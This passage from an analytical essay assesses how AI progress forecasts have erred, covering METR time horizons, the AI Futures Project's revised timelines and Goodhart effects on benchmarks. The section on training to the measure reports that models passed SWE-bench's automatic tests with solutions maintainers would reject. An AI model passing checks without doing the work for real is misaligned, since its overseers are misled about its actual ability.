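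Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will keep its meaning. A team can usefully divide up a month-long project, but not an hour of debugging. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size. Cotra thinks dividing projects this way probably won't fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But if it works even partly, the horizon could rise from weeks to years with little change in the agents' underlying ability.

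### The AI Futures Project's revision

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then improves very quickly. At first, progress was slower than in the scenario. In August 2025, tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. One reader called this strong evidence against the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve, which reached four hours by the end of that year. Another pointed out that the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 75%, while the scenario had it reaching 85% by the end of the month.

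Both readers were right about the near term. The 80% horizon was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026. According to the scenario's self-assessment earlier in 2026, overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and AI had sped up research by only 17% of the predicted amount.

By November, the assessment of research was very different. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's report on Anthropic to calculate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, they had published forecasts from their own model, and even the version with the most aggressive assumptions gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

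The forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

Their new dates come from several methods. Extending recent trends in various measures gives dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also ran their old model many times and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027. The median is later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

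This last method is the least convincing. A model that gave the actual outcome less than a 4% chance may be missing something, and the few runs that match that outcome have unusual settings. In most of them, for example, AI already chose research directions as well as a typical researcher in September 2026. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss but reached no strong conclusion.

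The outcome in this case is also an estimate. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3. The old model's error would then be much smaller, and the revision would look like an overreaction.

Forecasters have changed their minds like this before. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, many experts expected AGI soon, then moved their forecasts later in the second half of 2025. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* covers the next reversal. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later he called them "alien tools" that were transforming his profession.

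### Whether the errors have a pattern

The forecasts above, sorted by type of work, do suggest a pattern:

| Type of work | Too slow | Too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Mental work that is easy to check | The Putnam date; MATH in Steinhardt's contest; four questions in the 2022 tournament; the panel's 80% horizon; probably Cotra's forecast | The benchmark and horizon forecasts for 2025 in *AI 2027* |
| Writing and judgement | The school essay | None precise enough to score |
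| Physical work and technology | None in this group | Laundry; hydrogen; carbon capture |

A plausible reason is that attempts at software and mathematics are easy to repeat, unlike trials of a laundry robot or a hydrogen plant. But checking alone doesn't explain why models can write school essays, because no program can reliably mark one. Models learned to write essays from the huge amount of text on the web, so the supply of digital data may matter as much as checking.

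There is moderate evidence that forecasts are too slow on checkable work. The evidence looks stronger than it is because many of the misses share a cause. For example, the surprising scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all came from the same rapid improvement in language models. One could reasonably count three separate surprises: larger language models around 2022, reasoning models from late 2024, and the acceleration of 2026. If forecasts were equally likely to be too slow or too fast, there would be a one in eight chance of their being too slow all three times.

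The direction of the error also varied with the forecaster. Surveys and panels usually predicted slower progress than occurred, while *AI 2027* predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred. Adjusting a forecast toward faster progress may therefore improve a typical survey's predictions but could make a bold forecaster's worse.

The evidence for physical work is weak, because laundry is the only case in the table that involves AI, and climate technology depends on prices, subsidies and construction. There is almost no record for judgement. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised when models did poorly on METR's open-ended tasks, but his expectation had no number or date, so it can't be scored.

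### Training to the measure

A forecast can get the score right and still mislead people about the ability behind it. This happens when developers train for the kind of task that the marker measures. In simplified form,

score = general ability + skill specific to the test.

Suppose models have so far differed mainly in general ability, and a forecaster has learned that every extra point on a test goes with one extra point of success at real work. A developer then trains a model on problems similar to those in the test, and its score rises by 30 points, 20 of which are specific to the test. The forecaster expects success at real work to rise by 30 points, but it rises by only 10. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

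Pimpale and colleagues forecast the best score on SWE-bench Verified to within about six points, but the score had become a much poorer guide to useful programming. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog reports that OpenAI no longer considers the benchmark a good test of the best programming models, because some of its tests are faulty and models have seen solutions in training. The comment adds that METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass the automatic tests. The implied time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from about 50 minutes to about 8 when maintainers, rather than the automatic tests, judged its work.

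Training models to pass the tests explains only part of that gap. Maintainers also care whether code is readable and fits the rest of the project, which the automatic tests did not check. Even a model that had never seen the problems would probably score somewhat lower under human review. A gap that widened as developers trained more heavily on such tests would be stronger evidence that the training contributes to it.

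METR's own tasks may be vulnerable too. According to a comment under *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, the set then had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range where most progress occurred in 2025. Training on cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning code could therefore raise the horizon. If a model solved nine of the 14 instead of six, and nothing else affected the estimate, its horizon would rise about 2.7-fold on METR's curve with *b* = 0.6.

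Publishing a marker can turn it into a target. Cremer and Whittlestone worried that a map of key milestones would show researchers what to work on and so speed up the progress it was meant to warn about. AI might then reach a marker early because people were watching it, and the milestones that depend on it might not follow as expected.

### Milestones reached by an unexpected route

A milestone can also become less informative without anyone training for it. People usually choose a milestone because they think AI would need some broader ability to reach it. If AI reaches it another way, that is much weaker evidence of the broader ability.

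A made-up example shows how much less. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a system understands history well. A system that does would write a good essay 90% of the time, and one that doesn't would manage it only 1% of the time. After a good essay, the chance that the system understands history rises to

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 91%.

Now suppose a new training method lets systems without that understanding write a good essay half the time. A good essay then raises the chance that a system has the understanding to only 17%.

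Etzioni tested the understanding of Amazon's assistant Alexa by telling it that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on bag because it was too large, and asking what to do. Alexa had no answer, and Etzioni concluded that Alexa could not work out what "it" referred to. Such puzzles, called Winograd schemas, were supposed to require common sense about the physical world. But one reader of the response noted that GPT-2, which was trained only to predict text, had already raised the best score by a language model from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people. Another reader expected a test with such a fixed format to be easy to optimise for, and thought a conversation with a skilled questioner would reveal more.

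A milestone can be a sign of broad progress even when AI reaches it in an unexpected way. Few people had expected models to become good at conversation by learning to predict text, but their success was a sign of broad progress because the same training also taught them translation, programming and much else.

Mathematics may be a better example of a milestone that lost its original meaning. The researchers who expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants around 2050 expected machines to outperform people at every task only about a decade later. Anyone who had used the competition as a warning of human-level AI would have issued that warning in 2025, when robots still struggled with ordinary housework. One way to catch this mistake is to check whether AI has also reached the other milestones expected at about the same time. If it has reached only one, it more likely got there by a route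 specific to that task.
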